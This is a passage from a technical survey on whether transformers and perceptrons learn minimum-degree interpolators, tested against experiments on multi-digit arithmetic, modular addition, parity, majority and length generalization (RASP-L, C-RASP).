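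Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, created a similar gap at the front of the number with one training set in which both numbers had exactly four digits, so the thousands digit was never 0. Of the 81 pairs of nonzero digits, 45 add up to at least 10. The lowest-degree fit for unrelated symbols averages over the digits in training, so it favors a carry and puts a 1 in front of every shorter sum. But the network got all one- and two-digit sums right and 72.6% of three-digit sums. This again contradicts the version of the hypothesis that treats digits as unrelated, and the network had again seen 0 in other positions.

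The paper predicts a different result if both leading digits are always at least 6 in training. Every training sum then starts with a carried 1, and the paper predicts that the network will add a leading 1 to shorter sums too. The lowest-degree fit does the same, because a constant has degree 0. The paper gives no accuracy figures for this case.

### A position that is always zero

A digit position that is 0 in every training example is the closest decimal equivalent of a frozen bit, so a network with a minimum-degree bias should answer as if that digit were still 0.

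In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer decoder-only transformer on 10,000 sums of three-digit numbers, with zeros filling the positions reserved for longer numbers. The network correctly answered 1,054 for 349 + 705, but gave the same answer for 1,349 + 2,705. A larger network trained on three-digit multiplication gave 32,768 for 3,128 × 4,256, which is the product of 128 and 256. For all pairs of numbers below 10,000, the networks' answers were identical to those for the last three digits alone.

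In two further runs, Xu and colleagues froze a position other than the leading one, keeping either the units digits or the tens digits at 0 during training. The networks then ignored whatever appeared there, so a network trained without units would treat 347 + 285 as 340 + 280. Excess length wouldn't explain these errors, because the numbers were no longer than those in training, but the rule for a frozen position explains all three cases.

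Agreement of 100% is compatible with some leakage, because these networks choose the digit with the highest score. If the scores are a mixture of (1 − α) parts lowest-degree fit and α parts true sum, the wrong digit scores highest whenever α is below 1/2. The output probabilities, which give finer evidence, barely changed when the thousands digits in two example sums were changed. This suggests that leakage was well below 1/2, although it wasn't estimated. The results also count against a pure preference for small total weight, which would give every answer digit the same score on unseen inputs.

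The 2024 paper repeats the comparison with larger networks, more training data and more tasks. Xu and colleagues report how often each trained network's answer is correct and how often it equals the answer for the low digits alone. The table gives both rates for nine-digit inputs.

| Task | Longest numbers in training | Correct | Same as with high digits dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 4 digits | 0% | 100% |
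| Multiplication | 3 digits | 0% | 97.1% |
| Multiplication | 2 digits | 0% | 77.7% |
| Addition modulo 50 | 4 digits | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Addition modulo 100 | 4 digits | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 101 | 4 digits | 1.0% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 150 | 4 digits | 33.7% | 99.7% |
| Addition modulo 201 | 4 digits | 0.5% | 91.2% |
| Multiplication modulo 101 | 3 digits | 1.0% | 54.5% |

The network's answers match the prediction perfectly for ordinary addition, but less closely for multiplication. The network trained on one- and two-digit factors agreed with the prediction on 93.0% of three-digit products, and agreement fell steadily to 77.7% as the numbers grew. An exact minimum-degree interpolator would agree equally well regardless of the number of unseen digits. Apparently each new nonzero digit disturbs the network a little, and the disturbances add up. The effect is strongest for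 multiplication modulo 101, where agreement dropped from 86.6% on four-digit numbers to 54.5% on nine-digit ones.

### Why the modulus matters

The modular results are the best evidence in this group because the calculation accounts for success as well as failure. A remainder modulo 100 depends only on the last two digits, so a network that drops the high digits still reaches 100% accuracy, whereas a remainder modulo 101 depends on all the digits, and accuracy falls to 1%.

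The 1% looks like random guessing among 101 possible answers, but it follows from the dropped digits. Suppose training covers n digits, and A and B are the parts of the two numbers above those n digits. Dropping them lowers the sum by (A + B) × 10ⁿ. The remainder stays the same only if the modulus p divides this amount, which happens when A + B is a multiple of

p′ = p / gcd(p, 10ⁿ),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. This is true of about one pair in p′. For p = 150 and n = 4, the divisor is 50 and p′ is 3, so accuracy should be about 33%, as the network's was.

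The formula also gives the lengths at which accuracy should be exactly zero. With p = 201, A + B can't reach 201 for five-digit numbers, where A and B are single digits, or for six-digit numbers, where the sum is at most 198. The network scored 0.0% at both lengths and 0.5% at seven digits, where multiples of 201 first become possible.

This is what the degree hypothesis predicts, since divisibility determines whether the target depends on the unused positions. Xu and colleagues explain the failures without using degree. They argue that the failures can't come from an inability to represent the sum, because transformers can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. In training, the answer's digit just above the training length was always 0 or 1, and all higher digits were 0. They conclude that the trained network's output in those positions doesn't depend on the new input digits.

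The last step needs another assumption, because many functions that fit the training data depend on the new digits, and the approximation theorem doesn't determine which fitting function training will find. A minimum-degree bias would be enough, but so would any other tendency to ignore inputs that never vary in training. The experiments confirm that the networks drop the high digits, but they don't show why.

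The two accounts differ once the network encodes relative positions (the distance between digits) instead of each digit's place. Xu and colleagues argue that addition is translation invariant, meaning the same rule turns two digits and a carry into an answer digit in every column. A network with relative positions can therefore apply what it learned on low columns to high ones. By their argument, it fails at a column only if a carry depends on more columns than training covered. That requires the digits in each of n − 1 neighboring columns to add up to 9, which has probability 1/10ⁿ⁻¹, or one in a thousand for n = 4.

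Multiplication and addition modulo 101 have no such rule. In multiplication, each further digit of the product combines more pairs of digits. A polynomial with separate terms for every position can't express this distinction. Chen and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, which replaces single positions with repeating patterns, can express it and agrees with translation invariance about addition. Xu and colleagues ran no experiments with relative positions and rely on earlier work, which belongs with the tests on longer inputs.

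*Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) draws a more direct connection to degree. It cites Abbe and colleagues for the claim that length generalization is impossible in general unless the model gets extra information, such as the task's symmetries. The theorems Abbe and colleagues prove are narrower than this claim and don't cover transformers.

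### From two-digit to three-digit sums

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and tested them on three-digit numbers. The training set contains all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, so no local rule of addition is missing. The networks still failed, and Shintani repaired the failures one at a time.

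The first failure concerns layout. Training sums look like 49+07=056. A network with a learned label for each position got 92% of these right, but only 0.08% when each number had an extra leading zero, as in 049+007=0056. The extra zeros move the plus sign into a position that always held a digit in training. The degree calculation assumes a fixed layout, so it gives no definite prediction here. Three other systems of position labels, designed to reflect place value or symmetry, didn't help. Adding the second layout to training raised accuracy on it to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original layout to 59%.

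When training includes both layouts, the hundreds digits of the two inputs are always 0, as in the earlier calculation for an unused position. The lowest-degree fit therefore ignores those digits and uses the hundreds place of the answer only for a carry, so it gives 61 instead of 561 for 241 + 320.

The evidence supports this reading of the hundreds digit. Shintani compared the network's scores for the carry digit and the correct digit. The carry digit scored much higher in all three kinds of test sum, and the network almost never got the whole answer right (0%, 0% and 0.7% of the time). Extra copies of familiar examples changed little, but examples chosen to teach the hundreds digit made the correct digit score higher in all three cases, as the degree hypothesis also predicts.

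But the margin compares only two of the ten digits, and Shintani doesn't report how often the whole answer equals the sum of the last two digits of each number. That score made the comparison by Xu and colleagues convincing. So the hundreds position seems to act as a carry signal, but we don't know whether the network otherwise adds as if the hundreds digits were absent.

The third failure is harder to explain by degree. After the hundreds examples, the top two digits of the answer were correct in 31% to 69% of cases, depending on the kind of sum, but the last two digits were both correct in only 5% to 8%. The tens and units of a sum don't depend on the hundreds digits of the inputs, and the training set covers every pair of two-digit endings, so one would expect the network to get them right.

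A low-degree shortcut could account for some of this. In any column of a sum,

answer digit = column total + incoming carry − 10 × outgoing carry.

Shintani's networks write the answer from left to right. In a two-digit sum, the hundreds digit of the answer is the carry out of the tens column, so the network has already written that carry when it reaches the tens. It can therefore find the tens digit by subtracting ten times the previous digit from the column's total, which is a simpler function than wrapping around at 10. In the three-digit sum 241 + 320 = 561, the hundreds digit is 5, and this shortcut gives 6 − 50 = −44. A network that relied on the shortcut would make errors exactly when the digits it had already written were correct.

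The repair that worked best fits this idea. Shintani started with networks whose carry problem had been repaired, then added the same number of examples in each case but varied their content. The table shows the share of answers that were entirely correct.

| Added examples | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
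| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits together with the correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

The shortcut doesn't explain the errors that remained in a larger two-layer network. Among wrong answers with the top two digits right, 95% to 97% had only the tens digit wrong. On average, that digit was too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did, whereas the shortcut would make it too low in both cases. A further set of examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66% to 82%.

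The hypothesis also may not apply to these networks. It concerns networks that fit their training data, and the one-layer network with both layouts got barely half of the familiar sums right. Some of the later errors may be ordinary mistakes caused by too little capacity.

### The order in which networks learn the digits

Abbe and colleagues found that networks learn low-degree terms first, so the degree of each answer digit might determine when a network learns it. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *Shattered Compositionality*, although they withheld no digits and, instead of degree, measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells us about another.

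A transformer of NanoGPT's size, trained to add four numbers between 0 and 999, learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. People start with the units. The network's order was the same when it had to write the units first, and it persisted in networks ten times larger and in a pretrained language model with a billion parameters.

Degree correctly predicts that the thousands digit comes first. A larger hundreds digit in any one of the four numbers makes a larger thousands digit more likely, so even a function of a single position helps predict it. The units digit of the answer is a decimal version of parity. If even one of the four input units digits is unknown, all ten values are equally likely, so only functions of all four positions help predict it.

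The rest of the order does not match what we would expect if we consider each answer digit separately. The units, tens and hundreds digits each depend on the four digits in their own column, and the tens and hundreds digits also depend on carries from the columns to their right. The units digit therefore depends on four positions, the tens digit on eight and the hundreds digit on twelve. The network should learn the units digit second, but it learns it last.

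The column formula from the previous example resolves this. The thousands digit is the outgoing carry of the hundreds column. Given that carry, the hundreds digit is the sum of the input digits in its column plus the incoming carry, minus a known multiple of 10. The hundreds digit therefore determines the outgoing carry of the tens column, and so on down to the units. Each digit has a low degree given the digits to its left, so the network can learn the digits from left to right.

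Zhao and colleagues give essentially this explanation in terms of information. They prove that no single input digit carries information about any answer digit except the thousands, but that each carries information about the answer digit in its own column once the outgoing carry is known. To test the dependence directly, they replaced the thousands digits in the training answers with random ones, and the network failed to learn the other three. It also failed when they kept the correct digits but removed the thousands digit from the loss, with the error on the lower digits staying near 90%, the level of random guessing. A rule that assigns each answer digit its own degree wouldn't predict this. A rule that counts intermediate results might, but nobody has calculated it for these networks.

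When multiplying a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit, the network learned the product's digits from both ends at once. This order is easier to explain by degree, because the units digit depends on only two input digits, the first few digits depend mainly on the first few digits of the long number, and the middle digits depend on long chains of carries.

Learning several skills at once can produce what Zhao and colleagues call mixing errors, which they observed in sorting, not in addition. A network sorting four numbers sometimes outputs numbers that weren't in the input, such as one with the first three digits of one number and the last digit of another. In a test with two numbers that began with the same digit, this happened in 6.6% of cases when the second and last digits gave opposite orders, and in 3.6% when they gave the same order. The degree hypothesis does not apply to this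 difference, because the training data has no systematic gap that would let a simpler function fit it.

### Carries from more than one column away

The last pattern comes from pretrained language models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann argue in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) that these models look only one column ahead for a carry. A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 from left to right must produce the first digit before the rest. The tens column adds up to 9, so it produces a carry only if the units do. A model that uses only the tens column can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

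Mistral-7B and two sizes of Gemma 2 write one digit at a time. In tests, all three did well when the tens column was enough to determine whether to carry. They did much worse on the first digit when that column added up to 9, although the larger Gemma model handled many of the cases with a carry. Llama 3 writes three digits at a time, and even its 70-billion-parameter version made the same kind of error at the boundary between two groups of digits.

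In the larger Gemma model, they also took the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit from a sum with a carry, 347 + 482, and inserted it into sums without one. The probability of the original first digit fell by 50 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 49. This shows that information about the tens column affects the hundreds digit, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the units.

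According to Baeumel and colleagues, a model with this limit should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time when adding two numbers. That figure treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. Two random digits actually add up to 9 one time in ten, so a model that guesses half of those cases correctly would score 95%. The same correction lowers the prediction for four numbers from 87.8% to 85%. With two numbers and no example in the prompt, the smaller Gemma model scored 92.2%, Mistral 94.0% and the larger Gemma model 98.8%. The last score is higher than both predictions, so the larger Gemma model must sometimes use the units digits.

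Looking one column ahead is a lower-degree rule than exact addition, since it finds the carry from two digits instead of four. But it gets sums like 147 + 255 wrong, and pretraining data almost certainly includes such sums. Minimum-degree bias only predicts rules that fit the training data, so it doesn't predict this one. The errors look more like those of a network that has learned the low-degree part of a function but not yet the rest. Testing that would require a model with known training data and a measurement of how its carry depends on each column.

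## Tests on longer inputs: parity, majority and addition

Tests of length generalization on parity can use strings of the same length as the training strings but with more −1s than any of them, or strings with more bits. Anil and colleagues tried both in 2022 by fine-tuning large language models on parity, and Abbe and colleagues cite their work as evidence that both are difficult. The degree hypothesis predicts different errors for each, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

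### More −1s at a fixed length

Abbe and colleagues tested the first kind by training multilayer perceptrons to compute the parity of all 15 bits. They trained networks on strings with at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 −1s, and on all strings for comparison. A limit of 6 leaves 30% of the 32,768 strings for training, a limit of 7 leaves exactly half, and a limit of 10 leaves 94%.

As the limit fell, the coefficient on the full parity shrank and the weight on low-degree terms grew, as the hypothesis predicts. The drop in the coefficient is weak evidence, because it would also occur in the interpolator with the smallest total weight. With a limit of 7, that interpolator has a coefficient of 1/2 on the full parity, but about two thirds of its other weight is on products of 14 bits and only a tenth is on terms of degree 4 or less. The growth in low-degree weight therefore favors the degree hypothesis.

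The networks probably didn't come close to the exact lowest-degree fit. With a limit of 6, that fit's mean squared output over all strings is about 75 million, so a typical output would be in the thousands. A degree profile adds up squared coefficients, which loses their signs, so we can't tell from it whether the networks, like the exact fit, alternated between right and wrong answers as the number of −1s increased.

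Abbe and colleagues also used the idea to speed up training. If a network trained on strings with at most r entries of −1 learns a fit of degree r, raising r by one should add terms of only one new degree. They trained a perceptron in stages, raising r whenever the loss fell below 0.001. On 16-bit parity, this took fewer examples than ordinary training. It also succeeded on 30 bits, where ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples. These results agree with the hypothesis but don't depend on it, since earlier work had already shown that parity is easier to learn from strings with an uneven mix of +1s and −1s.

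### More positions

Chen and colleagues proved that the lowest-degree fit fails on every target that depends on positions held constant in training. They also proved, more generally, that short inputs contain no information about how the new positions affect the target, so any two functions that fit the training data have the same error when averaged over all possible targets. A network can succeed on longer inputs only if its architecture or training happens to favor the right function.

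A two-bit example shows how an architecture can do this. Suppose the target is 4x1 + 3x2, and x2 is +1 throughout training. The lowest-degree fit is 4x1 + 3, which is off by 6 when x2 = −1. Now suppose the model receives only the combination u = 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 instead of two separate bits. The only function of degree 1 in u that fits is 5u, which is the target itself. (The version that Chen and colleagues published also keeps the combination 0.6x1 − 0.8x2. With both available, 4x1 + 3 again has the smaller degree profile, so the example works only without the second combination.)

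### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports experiments with decoder-only transformers on seven tasks. The researchers trained the networks on examples of random length up to a maximum and tested them on longer ones, usually with 20 seeds per setting. An answer counted as correct only if every symbol in it was right.

| Task | Result on longer inputs |
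|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy a string of different symbols | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort a list | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 or more |
| Copy a string made of two symbols | Fails |
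| Parity | Chance at 5 or more symbols beyond training |
| Addition | Chance at 5 or more symbols beyond training |

The networks didn't fail on all seven tasks, as they should have if they had ignored every new position. Every position held varying symbols at some point in training, because the researchers filled the context window with several unrelated examples and shifted them to random places. By contrast, when Xu and colleagues trained networks on padded addition, the training data had only zeros in the high digits that the networks later dropped from long numbers. The two sets of results are compatible because the rule for a frozen position doesn't apply when the position varies. Predicting the errors in the shifted set-up would require the lowest-degree fit over the whole context window, which is much harder to calculate.

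Varied lengths mattered as well. Counting didn't extend at all when every training example had the same length.

The sorting result is less uniform than the table indicates. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that networks trained with different seeds can learn different algorithms, and that only a two-stage algorithm extends to longer lists. Even the two-stage networks varied in how well they extended after training on short lists, and none extended perfectly. The degree hypothesis predicts one function for each training set, so it can't by itself explain why the outcome depends on the seed.

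### Why chance accuracy on parity is weak evidence

A network that follows the lowest-degree fit for separate positions should score 50% on longer parity strings, the same as a network that has learned nothing, and the two differ only in which strings they get right.

| What the network has learned | Accuracy just beyond the training length | Strings it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 50% | No pattern |
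| Lowest-degree fit with separate positions | 50% | Those with an even number of −1s in the new positions |
| Lowest-degree fit based on the number of −1s | Close to 100% | All, until the number of −1s exceeds the most in training, then every second number |
| A function of the number of −1s that rarely changes sign | About 50% | Every second number of −1s within each range where the answer stays the same |

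The third row applies if the network treats all positions alike and training includes every string up to some length. A random string of 45 bits has about 22 entries equal to −1. Training up to length 40 includes strings with that many, so the network's fit should still be correct. The networks in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* scored at chance, which rules out this version of the hypothesis for them but doesn't distinguish between the first two rows.

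The degree hypothesis may not apply to the parity networks trained without intermediate steps, because they couldn't fit even their training data and minimum-degree bias is a claim about networks that do.

The fourth row comes from a limit on what small networks can represent. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (Zhu and Chiang, 2026) studies one-layer transformers. Without position labels, such a network's answer depends only on the share of 1s in the string. If its last part has h hidden ReLU units, the answer can change at most h + 1 times as that share rises from 0 to 1. Parity on n bits requires n changes, so no weights work when n > h + 1. With 8 units, parity is impossible from 10 bits onward.

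Such a network would also alternate between right and wrong answers as the number of −1s increases, whether or not training favors low degree. Alternating errors would therefore be better evidence for the hypothesis if they began exactly where the training data ended. The version with separate positions is easier to test, because one could sort existing results by whether the new positions contain an even or odd number of −1s.

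### Short programs instead of low degree

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* explains its results with a different measure of simplicity. RASP is a programming language for describing computations a transformer can perform, and RASP-L is a restricted version meant to include only those a transformer learns easily. A RASP-L program has no loops or branches. Each line processes the whole sequence at once and needs at most one transformer layer. Numbers are small integers, and a program can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

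According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to extend a task to longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it but fails on other inputs.

This has the same form as the degree hypothesis. In both, the network learns the simplest function that fits the training data and fails on other inputs if that function is wrong there. But a polynomial is defined on a fixed list of input positions, so it can't be applied to inputs of any length as a program can.

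The program for counting finds the two endpoints, looks at the last number written and either adds one or stops. The researchers gave their networks random sequences of numbers to check whether they behaved this way. The networks almost always added one to the previous number, whatever came before it. But they sometimes stopped too early, especially on sequences longer than those in training, which probably explains most of the counting failures.

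Parity has no such program. A transformer can't update a running total one bit at a time within a single pass, and if it adds up the whole string first, it must then determine whether a sum larger than any in training is odd or even. Ordinary addition requires matching up digits by position, which isn't allowed in RASP-L.

The conjecture doesn't predict how far beyond the training length a network will succeed. It is also hard to prove that a program is the shortest one, so classifying a task as difficult can depend on whether anyone has written a short program for it.

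### Reversed digits, index hints and scratchpads

If the difficulty comes from the computation a transformer has to do at each step, changing the problem's format should help. The researchers tested this by adding index hints, which are letters that mark the place of each digit. With hints, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 = a9b1, or b1a9 if the answer is reversed.

With hints, networks generalized to longer numbers with random digits whether they wrote the answer in normal or reversed order. A harder test used sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. At 50 digits, networks that wrote the answer in normal order failed completely on this test. Most networks that wrote it in reverse got every sum right once training included numbers longer than 40 digits.

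Degree gives a similar explanation for the difference. In reversed order, five digits are enough to determine the next digit of the answer, however long the numbers are: the two in its own column, the two in the previous column, and the answer digit just written there. In normal order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of both numbers.

Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so a rule that uses only the next few columns is almost always right in training. When the researchers made all chain lengths equally common in the training data, networks that wrote the answer in the normal order generalized to long chains too. Both hypotheses predict an improvement, because the simpler rule no longer fits the data.

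Networks did better on parity with a scratchpad, a space where they write intermediate results before the answer. After an initial plus sign, the network copied the letter of each 1 in the string, followed by a plus or minus sign for an even or odd count so far. For a0b0c1d1e0 it would write +c−d+. Some networks trained on strings of up to 30 bits then had perfect accuracy at 50 bits, as did all networks trained on up to 40. Each new sign is the opposite of the previous one, so the scratchpad turns a target of very high degree into a series of easy steps.

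Another scratchpad had the network write the sum of the bits modulo 10 before giving the parity. The networks learned the training data faster than with no scratchpad, but did not do significantly better on longer strings. The sum still depends on every bit, so most of the difficulty remains. A scratchpad made the results worse for finding the most frequent symbol.

Chen and colleagues explain why a scratchpad can help even though it makes the text longer. Writing an intermediate result attaches a symbol to each existing position of the underlying problem instead of adding new positions, which can make the target easier to learn.

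They also changed the position labels instead of the task. Ordinary relative labels record the distance between two symbols, but the distance between the digits to be added can change with the length of the numbers. Their RPE-Square labels compare each digit's distance from a landmark such as the plus or equals sign. They trained transformers on four-digit addition, with the units digit first and no padding, and tested them on five-digit addition. Ordinary relative labels failed, while RPE-Square reached nearly perfect accuracy after 200,000 training steps. The test numbers were only one digit longer, so this is a much weaker test of extrapolation than the one at 50 digits.

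### Programs that count

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, made the conjecture precise enough to prove results about it. They used C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions that meet some condition, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. Their version also lets programs use limited information about position, such as whether it is odd or even.

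Majority has a very short C-RASP program, which counts the 1s and the 0s and compares the totals. Huang and colleagues prove that parity has no C-RASP program. The reason is easiest to see for programs that do a single round of counting without using positions. At a fixed length, each comparison can change its result at most once as the number of 1s rises. A program has a fixed number of comparisons, so its output can change only a limited number of times, whereas parity changes with every additional 1.

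They also prove that the idealized transformers in their theory cannot add n-digit numbers. The amount of information that can pass from the first half of the input to the second grows only logarithmically with the input's length, which isn't enough to describe all the digits of the first number.

Their main theorem guarantees that an idealized learner succeeds on longer inputs for any task with a C-RASP program. The learner sees every input up to half the context length and chooses nearly the simplest transformer that fits them, based on the number of layers, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and other measures. Once the context is long enough, the chosen transformer is correct on inputs up to the full context length. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training finds this transformer.

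The experiments support the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. Their tasks included 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The transformers generalized to the longer test strings on the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. The researchers chose training settings partly by results at lengths up to 100, so the test isn't completely independent of inputs longer than those used in training.

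One of the 13 languages consists of even-length strings of a's. This is also a kind of parity, but the network can solve it by checking whether the last position is odd or even. In ordinary parity, a bit's position doesn't determine how many 1s came before it. Whether a transformer will succeed therefore depends on both the number of changes in the answer and where the network can find the information.

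### How long the training inputs need to be

The theorem by Huang and colleagues doesn't give the training length at which success begins, but Chen, Ma and Li (2025) calculate it in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* for a learner that always chooses the simplest function that fits. For one-layer C-RASP programs whose constants have precision T, training on inputs up to a length of order T² is enough. For a class of two-layer programs, the bound is a power of T whose exponent grows with the number of attention heads.

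Their results also show how much the measure of simplicity matters. If the learner prefers machines with the fewest states, training on strings of length up to 2c − 2 is enough to learn a target with c states. Parity needs only two states, one for even and one for odd, so strings of up to two bits are enough. The lowest-degree fit gets parity wrong on some longer strings, however long the training strings are. Although parity is extremely simple when measured by states, it is extremely complex when measured by degree, and transformers' failures on it seem to fit the degree measure better.

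Later work found limits to such guarantees. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) gives training lengths beyond which two idealized transformers that agree on short inputs must approximately agree on longer ones. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP as a whole. For transformers with fixed precision, the necessary training length can grow exponentially with the size of the program. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad for useful bounds, because some of its programs would require extremely long training strings.

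One apparent counterexample is the task of recognizing strings with an even number of a's and no more than k a's in total. A C-RASP program can do this for any fixed k, so transformers should eventually extend to longer strings, yet experiments had shown failures at values such as k = 50. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these failures by proving that a number of training strings exponential in k is enough. For similar tasks based on majority or a minimum count, the number grows only as a power of k.

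In the experiments, transformers generalized to longer strings much better on the majority and minimum-count tasks than on limited parity, as the researchers expected. But their theoretical result is an upper bound, so it is consistent with parity needing exponentially many examples but doesn't prove it.

The task also helps separate the two meanings of "longer". The strings that a network should accept have more positions than those in training but no more than k a's, so errors on them can't come from an unfamiliar number of a's alone.

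### Majority at ten times the training length

Majority is a good test because ignoring the new positions would lower accuracy by a predictable amount. Suppose a network trained on strings of up to 51 random bits is given a string of 511 random bits. If it followed the lowest-degree fit for separate positions, it would output the majority of the first 51 bits, which matches the true majority about 60% of the time.

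Zhu and Chiang trained one-layer transformers on strings of odd length up to 51 bits and tested them on random strings of up to 511 bits. At about ten times the training length, average accuracy over 20 seeds was 82.6% without position labels, 87.5% with labels based on sines and cosines, and 92.7% with rescaled positions.

This contradicts the prediction for separate positions, but it doesn't show that training favors the correct function. The first network can't distinguish positions, and the labels in the second repeat about every six positions. Neither can distinguish the first 51 bits from the rest, so the architecture ruled out the lowest-degree fit. The interleaved majority task of Huang and colleagues is more informative, because their networks learned a separate label for every position and still extended to longer strings. But Huang and colleagues placed each training example at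 a random position, so training also covered the labels that the longer strings needed.

Zhu and Chiang use one measure to explain why models handle longer inputs better on some tasks than on others. It is the share of parameter settings, within fixed bounds, that solve the task on every input of length n. For majority without position labels, this share shrinks in proportion to 1/(n log n). In indexing, the last symbol gives a position and the answer is the bit at that position. The share for their basic indexing model shrinks as 1/n³, and its accuracy at ten times the training length was 59.6%. The measure doesn't explain everything, since the sine and cosine labels improved results on majority even though they made its share shrink faster.

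Ranking the tasks by the degree of the target would give the opposite order. Indexing has coordinate degree 2, because it is a sum of terms that each combine the index symbol with one bit. Majority of n bits, with n odd, has degree n. The degree hypothesis claims only that a network learns a low-degree fit to its training data, not that low-degree targets extend to longer inputs. To predict success or failure from it, we have to know what the network treats as the same position at different lengths.

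## Direct tests against other explanations at fixed length

When all inputs have the same length, the lowest-degree fit is a single function. We can then find withheld inputs where its output differs from what a rival explanation predicts, and see which answer the network gives.

### A conjunction of 20 bits

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports a test of this kind. The target is the AND of 20 bits, which is 1 if every bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. (Writing the bits as 0 and 1 is simpler here and doesn't change any degrees.) In half the training examples all 20 bits are 1, and in the other half exactly one of the first 15 is 0, so the last five bits are always 1. The test examples have the same form, except that the single 0 is always among the last five.

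No training string contains more than one 0, so a linear function of the bits b1 to b20 fits:

b1 + b2 + … + b15 − 14.

This function equals 1 when all the bits are 1, and 0 when one of the first 15 is 0. It is the minimum-degree interpolator, because the training data determines these 15 coefficients for any linear fit and the minimum-degree interpolator never depends on bits that were constant in training. It gives 1 on every string with a 0 among the last five bits, where the correct answer is 0. Half of the test examples are the string of all 1s, so a network that had learned this function would score 50%.

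The transformer, a two-layer causal decoder, scored 100%. The researchers explain this with RASP-L, their language for programs that transformers learn easily. One line of RASP-L can search the whole string for a 0. Skipping the last five positions would take extra code without improving the fit.

They add that multilayer perceptrons don't behave this way. Ordinary linear regression may help explain why. Starting from zero weights, it splits the −14 equally among the constant and the five inputs that are always 1, so each gets about −2.3. Changing one of those inputs to 0 then raises the output from 1 to 3.3, when it should fall to 0.

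The score of 100% is narrow evidence, because training covers only 16 distinct strings and the test adds only five new ones. Another linear function,

b1 + b2 + … + b20 − 19,

also fits the training data, and it is right on all five. It has the same degree as the minimum-degree interpolator and loses only on the degree profile, because it has 20 linear coefficients instead of 15. So the result contradicts the exact prediction, but not a looser preference for low degree. Since the network only chooses between the symbols 0 and 1, its accuracy can't reveal whether it learned this function or the AND. If any output above 1/2 counts as a 1, the two agree on all 1,048,576 strings.

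The training loss may also have helped. It covered the input bits as well as the answer, so the network learned to predict each bit from the earlier ones. No training string has two 0s, so checking whether a 0 has already appeared helps predict the next bit. Training therefore encouraged the network to look for 0s, independently of the target.

### What changes when some bits are irrelevant

Abbe and colleagues (2024) reply that such results are "boundary cases", which arise when all or nearly all input bits matter. They support this by measuring leakage in two parity tasks while adding irrelevant bits.

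The first task was two-bit parity without the pattern (−1, −1). The transformer had a strong minimum-degree bias on this task even when the strings were very short. The second task was four-bit parity with x0 frozen at +1. With no irrelevant bits, the transformer almost recovered the true parity. Adding a few irrelevant bits made the coefficient on x0x1x2x3 drop rapidly, and the transformer learned x1x2x3 instead, as the hypothesis predicts.

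A weak bias toward low degree doesn't explain the recovery in the four-bit case. A network with no bias toward either x1x2x3 or x0x1x2x3 would split the weight equally, giving a leakage of 1/2 and an output of 0 on the withheld strings. Leakage near 1 means the network was biased toward the higher-degree function. The earlier rough penalty for random features gives a leakage of 1/(d + 1) for this task, which is only 0.2 at d = 4.

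Symmetry might explain it, if a network's answer depends only on how many bits are −1. The training strings in the four-bit task contain from zero to three −1s, so the count determines the answer for seven of the eight withheld strings. In the conjunction, training covers strings with no 0 and strings with one 0, which determines the answer for every test string. In two-bit parity, however, the withheld string has two −1s and no training string has more than one, so the count doesn't determine the answer. This is also the task in which the transformer kept its bias. Once the string contains irrelevant bits, a function of the count no longer fits the training data.

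Abbe and colleagues leave the cause open, and they tested parities, not the conjunction. One could test their reply by placing the 20-bit conjunction in longer strings whose extra bits are random. If they are right, a few extra bits should make the network ignore 0s in the five frozen positions. If the network still detected those 0s, the reply would be wrong. But if it ignored them, that wouldn't count against the RASP-L explanation, because a program for the longer strings would need extra code to pick out the 20 relevant positions.

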